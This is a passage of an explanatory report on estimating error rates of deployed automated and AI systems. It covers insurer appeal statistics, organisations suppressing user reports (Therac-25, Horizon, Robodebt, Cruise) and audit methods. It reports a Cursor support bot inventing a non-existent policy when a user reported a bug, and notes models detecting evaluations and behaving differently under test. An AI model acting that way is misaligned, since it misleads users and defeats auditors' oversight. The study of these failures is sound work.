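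Losing an appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, had pins in her leg and couldn't walk. According to the complaint, the independent reviewer ruled on 27 September 2023 that ending her nursing care was inappropriate. UnitedHealth then issued new denials, and on 10 October the same organisation ruled that she no longer needed the care, although she was still waiting for the operation to remove the pins. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issues new denials after every successful appeal to wear patients down, which the company denies.

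### What the company says, and where the case stands

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case and decides without relying on nH Predict.

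The program could still affect denials indirectly. The company says coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay. If it forecasts too short a stay, a coordinator might review the patient too early or too often, and each review could lead to a denial. The plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the forecasts, and set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. The company denies this too.

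Patients can't easily find out which account fits their own case. The plaintiffs say that naviHealth refuses to show patients and doctors the nH Predict report because it is proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this, and a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the company shares the tool with providers and caregivers. But the company's memorandum says that a patient whose nursing coverage is ending gets a detailed explanation only if they appeal. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons.

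The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over its analyses of nH Predict, records of its internal AI review board, and the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 patients. According to Becker's, she refused to make the company disclose the source code.

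In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth's amended answer, filed three days later, notes that the court has not yet certified a class. Until it does, the case concerns only the named plaintiffs.

The lawsuit may end without establishing an error rate, because the court has said it can resolve the remaining claims by comparing what the company did with what it promised. The court doesn't have to decide whether any patient needed more care. We would learn more from a medical review of the 300 patients' files than from the reversal rate, if the patients were picked at random.

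### What a reversal rate can prove

Suppose the plaintiffs are right that patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Assume also that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 (0.18%), if all the unchecked ones were correct, to 9,998 (99.98%), if they were all wrong.

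In general:

lowest possible share of wrong denials = share appealed × share of appeals reversed

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share not appealed

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits equally. Only more appeals, or a check of the unappealed denials, can narrow the gap.

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers across the Medicare Advantage market fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they appealed.

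The health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the kind of care at issue in the Lokken case, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). The report covers 19 companies in June 2024, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies denied 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

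For comparison, KFF reports that people with marketplace plans appealed about 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. The table applies the formula to each set of figures.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2023 | 1% | 44% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
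| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The upper limits are nearly useless, but the lower limits for Medicare Advantage are informative. If a reversal means the insurer should have approved the request originally, at least one in six denials of admission to a nursing facility was wrong.

An overturned denial doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the patient's doctor may have supplied some documents only on appeal. The insurer would then have been right to refuse the original request based on the documents it had, though the patient still waited for care they needed. A partial reversal is also ambiguous, because the insurer may have been right about the part that wasn't reversed.

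Most decisions are approvals, so even a correct figure for the share of denials that were wrong wouldn't be the error rate of the whole system. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals and has pressed for more scrutiny of these denials, reports that naviHealth handled half of all the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's data. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for those that used other contractors. When patients or providers appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97% of them. If all of naviHealth's denials had been wrong and all its approvals right, it would have decided 14% of requests wrongly. Some approvals may also have been wrong, but patients have no reason to appeal an approval.

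The 97% reversal rate probably isn't a measurement of nH Predict, so it may not support the plaintiffs' 90% figure. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before these data. The reversal rate across all 19 companies was almost as high. Most of the named plaintiffs' complaints concern UnitedHealth ending payment for a stay it had already approved, not refusing admission.

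### Who appeals

Denials that nobody appealed may not have been wrong as often as the rest, because patients don't appeal at random. An appeal takes time, knowledge and often somebody's help. According to the Lokken complaint, a hospital case worker appealed for Darlene Buckner after her heart surgery and won within a day. Frank Perry lost his formal appeals, but after one denial his wife, a doctor, phoned the company and eventually got it to pay. A patient without such help might have gone home, and the insurer would have recorded an uncontested denial.

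People are also more likely to appeal if they expect to win. A doctor who knows that the insurer overlooked a test result will probably appeal, while one who suspects the request was weak may not bother. This would make the reversal rate on appeals higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. There is also some selection in the other direction, because the sickest patients may have the strongest cases but the least energy to pursue them. People who can't pay for care while they wait may also leave the facility before anyone rules on their appeal.

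Reversal rates don't follow a simple pattern that could be used to correct for this. In KFF's analysis of Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser patients appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. If people always appealed their strongest cases first, reversal rates should be highest where appeals are rarest. The ambulance and equipment figures fit that pattern, but Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate of the insurers KFF compared.

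The change over time is better evidence about the denials that people don't appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appeals in every year. If the denials were otherwise similar, the additional appeals must have been nearly as strong as the earlier ones, and some of the denials that people still don't appeal are probably just as easy to reverse. But insurers' rules and enrollment also changed during this period, so the years aren't fully comparable. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general as saying that the 95% reversal rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". That is a fair reading, but the rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

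To estimate that number in an earlier study, published in 2022, HHS OIG drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records for some of them. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

The auditors' 13% error rate is far below the reversal rate of more than 80% in the same year, but both can be true because only 7.5% of denials were appealed. Insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials in 2019 (7.5% × 80%). If the auditors would have judged all of those reversed denials wrong, the remaining 7 percentage points came from the 92.5% of denials that nobody appealed, and about 8% of the unappealed denials were wrong. If the auditors would have judged none of the reversed denials wrong,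 because the appeals succeeded on new documents, about 14% of the unappealed denials were wrong. In either case, unappealed denials were wrong much less often than the reversal rate suggests.

The calculation is approximate because the sample was small and covered a single week. The 13% is also an average over many kinds of care, so it can't be applied to nursing facilities in 2024, where successful appeals alone amounted to 17% of denials. Still, there were 4.1 million denials in 2024, and if 8% of those that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be about 290,000 wrong denials.

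## How have user reports been withheld, dismissed or silenced?

The organisation responsible for an error sometimes prevents reports of it from having any effect, even when they are repeated and detailed. It may tell each person who reports the error that nobody else has the problem, or blame them for it. It may also settle or concede cases before they set a public precedent, forbid customers or staff to disclose faults, delete the records needed to check an output, or leave facts out of its reports to a regulator.

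Some of these tactics discourage later reports too. If a helpdesk tells a user that the system is working and that nobody else has complained, the user may decide the mistake was their own.

The best-documented cases come from three older automated systems: a radiation machine, an accounting system and a scheme for calculating welfare debts. None used machine learning, so they provide little evidence about how often AI systems fail, but they are still useful for understanding how organisations treat people who report failures.

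### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

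The first patient, in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this wasn't possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, the company's engineers said no. The machine injured a second patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL investigated, suspected a faulty switch and wrote to four American users, asking them to check the position of a part before each treatment. AECL didn't mention in the letter that a patient had been hurt.

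In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered the trays that shape the beam, her chemotherapy and her heating pad as possible causes, and X-rayed the pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They wrote to AECL at the end of January. A technical support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then, AECL had known about the Hamilton injury for almost seven months, and the Georgia patient had sued in November. The hospital recorded the injury as "cause unknown".

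The machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a man in March 1986 while its display showed a large underdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked AECL about other overexposures, and that its staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, and both men later died.

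The answer that there were no other cases was damaging because a single burn can have many causes, while similar burns at several hospitals suggest that the machine is at fault. Suppose that each of the 11 clinics had a 2% chance per year of seeing such a burn for some unrelated reason (an invented figure). The chance that at least one clinic would see one in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, but the chance that three or more would is about 0.1%. AECL could compare the cases, but each hospital knew only about its own. Leveson and Turner point out that the Yakima staff had no reason to investigate further once they had heard that there were no other incidents.

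After the second Tyler accident, Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose occurred when she corrected a mistyped treatment from X-ray to electron within about eight seconds, while the software was setting the magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software kept the old settings. An AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

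A user found this fault ten months after the first accident. The Texas health department alerted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which declared the machine defective in May 1986. A different software fault caused the sixth overdose in January 1987, and AECL recalled the machine for extensive changes.

None of this proves that AECL meant to conceal the accidents. The company seems to have had no proper system for following up reports, so the supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about the Hamilton accident. If Hager's account is right, the answer in Tyler is harder to explain by ignorance, because a quality assurance manager should have known about an injury that had already led AECL to modify the machine.

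### Horizon

British post offices have used versions of Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, since about 1999. Bugs sometimes made it show cash shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office held the postmasters, who ran branches under contract, liable for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

According to the first volume of findings from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as it was introduced. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known about the errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

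Many postmasters complained that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. One of them was Martin Griffiths, whose branch showed growing shortfalls from about 2009. He, his wife and his parents repaid the Post Office from their savings. His sister tried to convince him that other postmasters had the same trouble, but by then he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013. The inquiry relied on his family's account and made no findings about the details of individual cases.

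Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a Post Office branch in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing before auditors arrived in October 2008. She says she got no meaningful help. The Post Office suspended her, asked her for more than £93,000 and prosecuted her. She eventually pleaded guilty and received an 18-month prison sentence. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

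The way the Post Office handled shortfalls also hid software errors. If a postmaster repaid money that had never been missing, the branch's accounts balanced and the error looked like a settled debt. Guilty pleas led to convictions that seemed to confirm the Horizon software's figures. But the inquiry's chair has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to admit false accounting because this made an immediate prison sentence less likely. A high conviction rate was therefore poor evidence that the accounts were right.

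About 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon evidence, and about 10,000 are eligible for financial redress. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them later took the Post Office to court. In 2019, two decades after Horizon's rollout began, a judge accepted their main arguments.

Computer Weekly reports that the claimants were especially helped by evidence from two people who knew the system from the inside. One was Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee. The other was Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account, whom the Post Office had called as its own witness. The trial showed that the Post Office had known about problems and hadn't told the postmasters.

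Some postmasters also lost their contracts. A document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry quotes the judge as saying the Post Office terminated the contract of Alan Bates, who later led the claimants, while he was challenging Horizon's accuracy. Bates believes this was the reason, according to the quoted passage, which establishes only the timing.

The inquiry's finding that employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" covers both concealment and neglect. Its chair left the detailed evidence to a later volume, and he has no power to decide whether anyone committed a crime. But the case against the Post Office as an institution doesn't depend on what each employee knew, because the Post Office told courts that the data were wholly reliable while postmasters were reporting that they weren't.

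### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. When it lacked details of someone's earnings, it spread their annual income evenly over the year. For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His tax record would show A$26,000, which is an average of A$1,000 over each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

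Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, says the scheme continued from 2015–16 to 2019 despite numerous first-tier decisions against income averaging. Those decisions weren't public. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, but it neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times.

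Suppose 1,000 people receive the same kind of unlawful debt, and ten of them go to the tribunal and win. The other 990 can cite the rulings if they are public. If the rulings are private, even the ten winners may not know about each other, and a department that doesn't change its method gives up ten debts and can still collect the rest.

The Commission found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed if people had understood the decisions. This finding describes an effect and doesn't prove that officials declined to appeal to avoid publicity. An agency may reasonably choose not to appeal a loss in a small case, but that explanation becomes weaker as it keeps losing on the same point and using the same method.

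Other findings are harder to explain innocently. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Commission concluded Christian Porter, a former minister, misled the public about how often people complained and whether the scheme was fair and lawful. The advocacy group Self-Employed Australia quotes a passage in which the Commission describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Because that passage is about hiding a legal problem, it supports a charge of deliberate concealment more strongly than the unappealed rulings do.

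Litigation eventually exposed the problem. In 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a ruling that November, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before then.

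The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions or implications for welfare policy. It also recommended systems for alerting senior officials to such decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle.

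### Cruise's crash report

The strongest AI case concerns a regulator rather than a user's complaint. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless car company, ran taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Its detection system missed that she was underneath, and the vehicle then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

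According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a video call the next morning but didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties stopped the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report was supposed to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but didn't correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash.

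In 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case on condition that it comply with the agreement for three years. The regulator, NHTSA, imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024). California had already revoked the company's licence, and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

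NHTSA had the video within a day, so any official who watched it would have seen the dragging. But the false report could have misled anyone who relied on the written record, for example to count how often driverless cars moved after hitting someone. An error can therefore be missing from a regulator's statistics even when the regulator has evidence of it.

### Deleted audio and an invented policy

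Some medical transcription tools delete the recording that would show whether a note is accurate. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and found that about 1% of the transcriptions contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, such as false references to violence.

That October, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool was based on Whisper, erased the original audio for what it called "data safety reasons". Doctors were supposed to check the notes, but once the audio was gone, they could compare a doubtful sentence only with their own memory or the patient's, and an auditor couldn't check it at all.

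The 1% figure comes from tests of an older version of Whisper, partly on speakers with a language disorder. Nabla had adapted the model for medical use, so the figure isn't an error rate for Nabla. Deleting recordings of medical visits also protects patients' privacy. A clinic could get much of that protection and still check for errors if it kept each recording until the doctor had approved the note, and kept a small random sample for longer with patients' consent.

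The case of Cursor, an AI programming tool, fits neglect better than deception, though some accounts say the company misled its customers. In April 2025, users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them asked customer support, an AI bot that signed itself "Sam" blamed a new policy that did not exist. The user posted the answer online, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder then apologised and said that a security change had probably caused the logouts and that the company would label AI replies in its support emails.

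The bot had treated a bug report as a question about policy and answered it falsely. A customer who believed the answer would have had no reason to report the bug again. The answer resembles the reply to the Yakima hospital, except that there is no sign that anyone at Cursor knew it was false when the bot sent it. Public complaints exposed the error within days.

| AI case | What is established | Type of evidence | Best classification |
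|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The company left the dragging out of its crash reports | Admission, in a criminal case | Concealment |
| Nabla | The tool deleted audio needed to check notes | Company's statement to reporters | Privacy measure that also hid errors |
| Cursor | A support bot invented a policy | Admission by a co-founder | Neglect |
| UnitedHealth | Patients say they couldn't see the nH Predict report; the company denies withholding it | Allegation, in a lawsuit | Unproven |

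Proven suppression of user reports about AI appears to be much rarer than neglect. None of these four cases shows that a company knowingly silenced users who reported an AI error. Unread surveys, narrow tests and misleading metrics are far better documented.

That comparison probably understates suppression, because successful suppression leaves little public evidence. It took about four years for a court to establish that Robodebt was unlawful, and two decades for a court to vindicate the postmasters. If an AI company had started dismissing valid reports in 2024, the public might not know yet. This is a reason to keep looking, but not to assume that every company with few complaints is hiding them.

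### Contract terms that forbid disclosure

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s displeased the software company Oracle. The clauses block well-run tests as well as flawed ones. Vendors argue that a badly configured test can make a good product look slow or inaccurate, which is true, but they can publish a rebuttal to such a test. If an AI vendor used a DeWitt clause, a hospital that had measured its transcription tool's error rate might be unable to warn other hospitals.

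Courts don't always accept terms that restrict reviews. In 2003, a New York court ruled against Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, over a notice that prohibited customers from publishing reviews or test results without the company's consent.

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further for standard contracts that customers can't negotiate. It voids terms that stop individuals from reviewing a product or assessing its performance, or that penalise them for doing so. It doesn't protect defamatory reviews or the disclosure of trade secrets, and it doesn't apply to employment contracts. A person who pays for a chatbot under standard terms is therefore reasonably well protected if they publish examples of its mistakes, but a company that negotiated its own contract is not covered.

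Health software has a separate rule because hospitals' contracts with suppliers of electronic records sometimes restricted what doctors could say about faults. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a 2020 rule under it prohibit developers of certified health software from restricting communication about subjects including its usability, its security and users' experiences. Developers may restrict some disclosures, such as those about parts of the software that users don't see, but they can't stop someone from reporting a safety hazard to a government agency.

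Unlike the consumer law, this rule covers the hospital as well as the individual doctor. Its main weakness is that it applies only to developers with certified products. An AI scribe from a company with no certified software could fall outside it, even if the scribe makes the kinds of errors the rule was meant to reveal.

### Protection for staff

Staff can often see what individual users can't, such as how many others have reported the same fault, which is why Richard Roll's evidence about Horizon was valuable. But staff also have more to lose by speaking out. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the terms. The episode shows that OpenAI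 had a way to discourage criticism, but not that it used it to hide user-facing errors.

Legal protection for AI staff depends on where they work and what they report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

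Most user-facing errors fall far below that threshold. An engineer who discovered that a tax chatbot was giving thousands of people the wrong deadline probably couldn't rely on this law. General whistleblower laws might help if the company was also breaking the law, for example by lying to a regulator. But it isn't always illegal to give wrong answers or to decide not to count them.

The European Union's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. This is wider than the Californian law because the breach doesn't have to threaten a catastrophe, but it still excludes faults that don't breach the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public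 health or national security. Even this bill wouldn't clearly cover someone who reported an ordinary but widespread error.

### When is confidentiality justified?

Operators have good reasons to keep some reports private. A complaint about a medical note may contain a diagnosis, and a chatbot log may contain a confession or a home address. Privacy justifies removing those details, limiting who can read the original and deleting it once nobody needs it, but it doesn't usually justify hiding the number of complaints or the kinds of fault they described. AECL could have told its users that a patient had been injured in Hamilton without naming her. The Australian tribunal could have published its reasoning on income averaging without identifying the people who had appealed. A count can identify someone in a very small group, but an operator can then combine counts from several months or sites.

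An operator facing a lawsuit may also have to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, and may reasonably avoid speculating about the cause of an injury before investigating. Parties often keep settlement amounts secret too. But the fact that a fault exists is separate from legal advice about it. A pending case does not justify telling other people who still use the system that it is safe or that nobody else has complained.

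Security is a stronger reason for temporary silence. If a report explains how to make a chatbot reveal other customers' data, publishing it immediately could help attackers. Security researchers therefore often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Most wrong answers don't justify such a delay. Reporting publicly that a chatbot misstates a refund deadline gives attackers nothing to exploit, and it lets users check the deadline elsewhere. Even with a real vulnerability, the operator can often warn users to stop using a feature without explaining how the attack works.

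Operators may also want to verify a report before repeating it. When Therac-25 users complained at a 1986 meeting about how little information they had received, AECL's representative replied that the company did not wish to spread rumours. That is a fair reason not to announce an unconfirmed cause, but AECL could have told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it had received a report of a similar injury and did not yet know what had caused it.

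## How can an outsider measure the error rate of a deployed system?

An outsider can check a system's outputs directly instead of relying on complaints or on what the operator chooses to log and publish. The hard parts are getting outputs that represent ordinary use and knowing the right answers. A researcher with no special access can only ask the system questions. An auditor can check answers that real people received if users help, and can sample at random from everything the system produced if the operator helps. The statistical methods are mostly decades old, but the practitioners whose views Rao and colleagues collected repeatedly asked for more guidance on measuring AI systems in use.

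### How many outputs to check

Suppose an auditor draws outputs at random and an expert decides whether each one is wrong. The share of wrong outputs in the sample is an estimate of the true error rate. For the estimate to fall within a chosen margin of the true rate 95% of the time, the auditor needs roughly this many outputs:

number of outputs = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the error rate the auditor expects. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point:

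1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A margin of two percentage points takes about 456 outputs, a quarter of the 1,825 needed for a margin of one point. The size of the service hardly matters, so 1,825 outputs are enough whether the system gives a million answers a year or a billion. But the auditor has to pick them at random. If the operator picks them, or users volunteer them, a larger sample can make the estimate more precise without correcting any bias in the selection.

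An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can't conclude that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 300 outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. An auditor has to check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of an error that occurs once in 10,000.

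The 3/n rule applies only to outputs that somebody has checked, so an operator can't use it on 300 answers just because nobody complained about them. If only 0.6% of errors reach the log, as in the imaginary chatbot's first period, the log would have a 16% chance of being empty even if all 300 answers were wrong.

### Asking test questions

A researcher without special access can ask a system a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. In a careful audit, researchers use questions that people really ask and determine the correct answers before grading. They submit each question as an ordinary user would and hide the system's name from the graders.

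The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions drawn from real searches, such as why Justin Trudeau resigned, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, and project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists found.

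The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim. Missing context affected 14% of answers and significant inaccuracies 20%, so the 45% figure is not the share that contained false information.

The 45% figure also weights the four assistants equally. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, Copilot in 37%, ChatGPT in 36% and Perplexity in 30%. If people asked ChatGPT 80% of their news questions and divided the rest equally among the other three, about 38% of the answers they received would have a significant issue.

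The measured error rate also depends on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different average, and asking the same 30 in more languages doesn't remove that uncertainty. Each question also came with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would include. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences.

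The BBC had run an earlier round by itself in December 2024, and comparing its answers from the two rounds suggests some improvement. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The second round also used different questions, which the organisers had to choose further in advance. These probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants struggle with. On the other hand, the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of at least three.

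EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. News coverage of its campaign in July 2026, including Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that the developers have since replaced or updated.

Researchers have tested newer models on questions about voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) compiled full answers from official sources to 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, then put the questions to six models in English and Spanish in June 2026. NPR reported the results of another study, which tested seven chatbots in October. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises those results and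 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of them.

| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| October study, from Bot Mutiny | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
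| October study, from Bot Mutiny | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The two studies found similar shares of outdated or inaccurate answers in English. De la Fuente and colleagues considered all of their 12% potentially misleading, while the October researchers said this of fewer than half of theirs. A reported error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the grading rules.

Error rates also depend on how many claims each answer makes. *Introducing NewsBench*, a company blog post by forumai, counts an answer as faulty if it has at least one inaccuracy. By that standard, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers were faulty, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. A system that gives long, detailed answers can therefore have a high error rate per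 answer even if few of its claims are wrong.

### What scripted audits leave out

De la Fuente and colleagues list several ways their test differed from real use. They asked each question in a single message with no history, although real users add details and ask follow-up questions. They reached five of the six models through a developer interface, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps. They also chose the ten states partly because election rules there were changing or in dispute, so the error rates they measured are probably higher than the national ones.

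They also asked each question only once, and a model can give different answers to the same question. This matters less for the average than for comparisons between models. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points for GPT-5.5 (89% accurate and complete) and 8 points for Sonnet 4.6 (64%). GPT-5.5 was clearly better, but the differences between Sonnet, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark, which all scored between 61% and 66%, could be due to chance.

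Repeated testing can show how much answers vary. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and a few gave inconsistent answers. Full Fact graded the responses to only 22 questions by hand, too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

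Auditors can also imitate different kinds of user. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers collected answers from Google's AI in a private browsing session and through an account with an election-sceptic browsing history. Google's output changed while they were working, so an audit can be partly out of date before publication.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Rao and colleagues mention cases in which models detected that someone was evaluating them. An operator could also recognise a burst of similar questions from one account. Auditors can reduce this risk by wording questions naturally and spreading them over time and across accounts.

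### Using incident databases

Public incident databases, which often draw on news reports, don't require access either. One OECD entry, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, covers the Ontario auditor general's findings about AI medical note-takers. The entry has an AI-generated summary, labels for the industry and type of harm, and a list of news articles.

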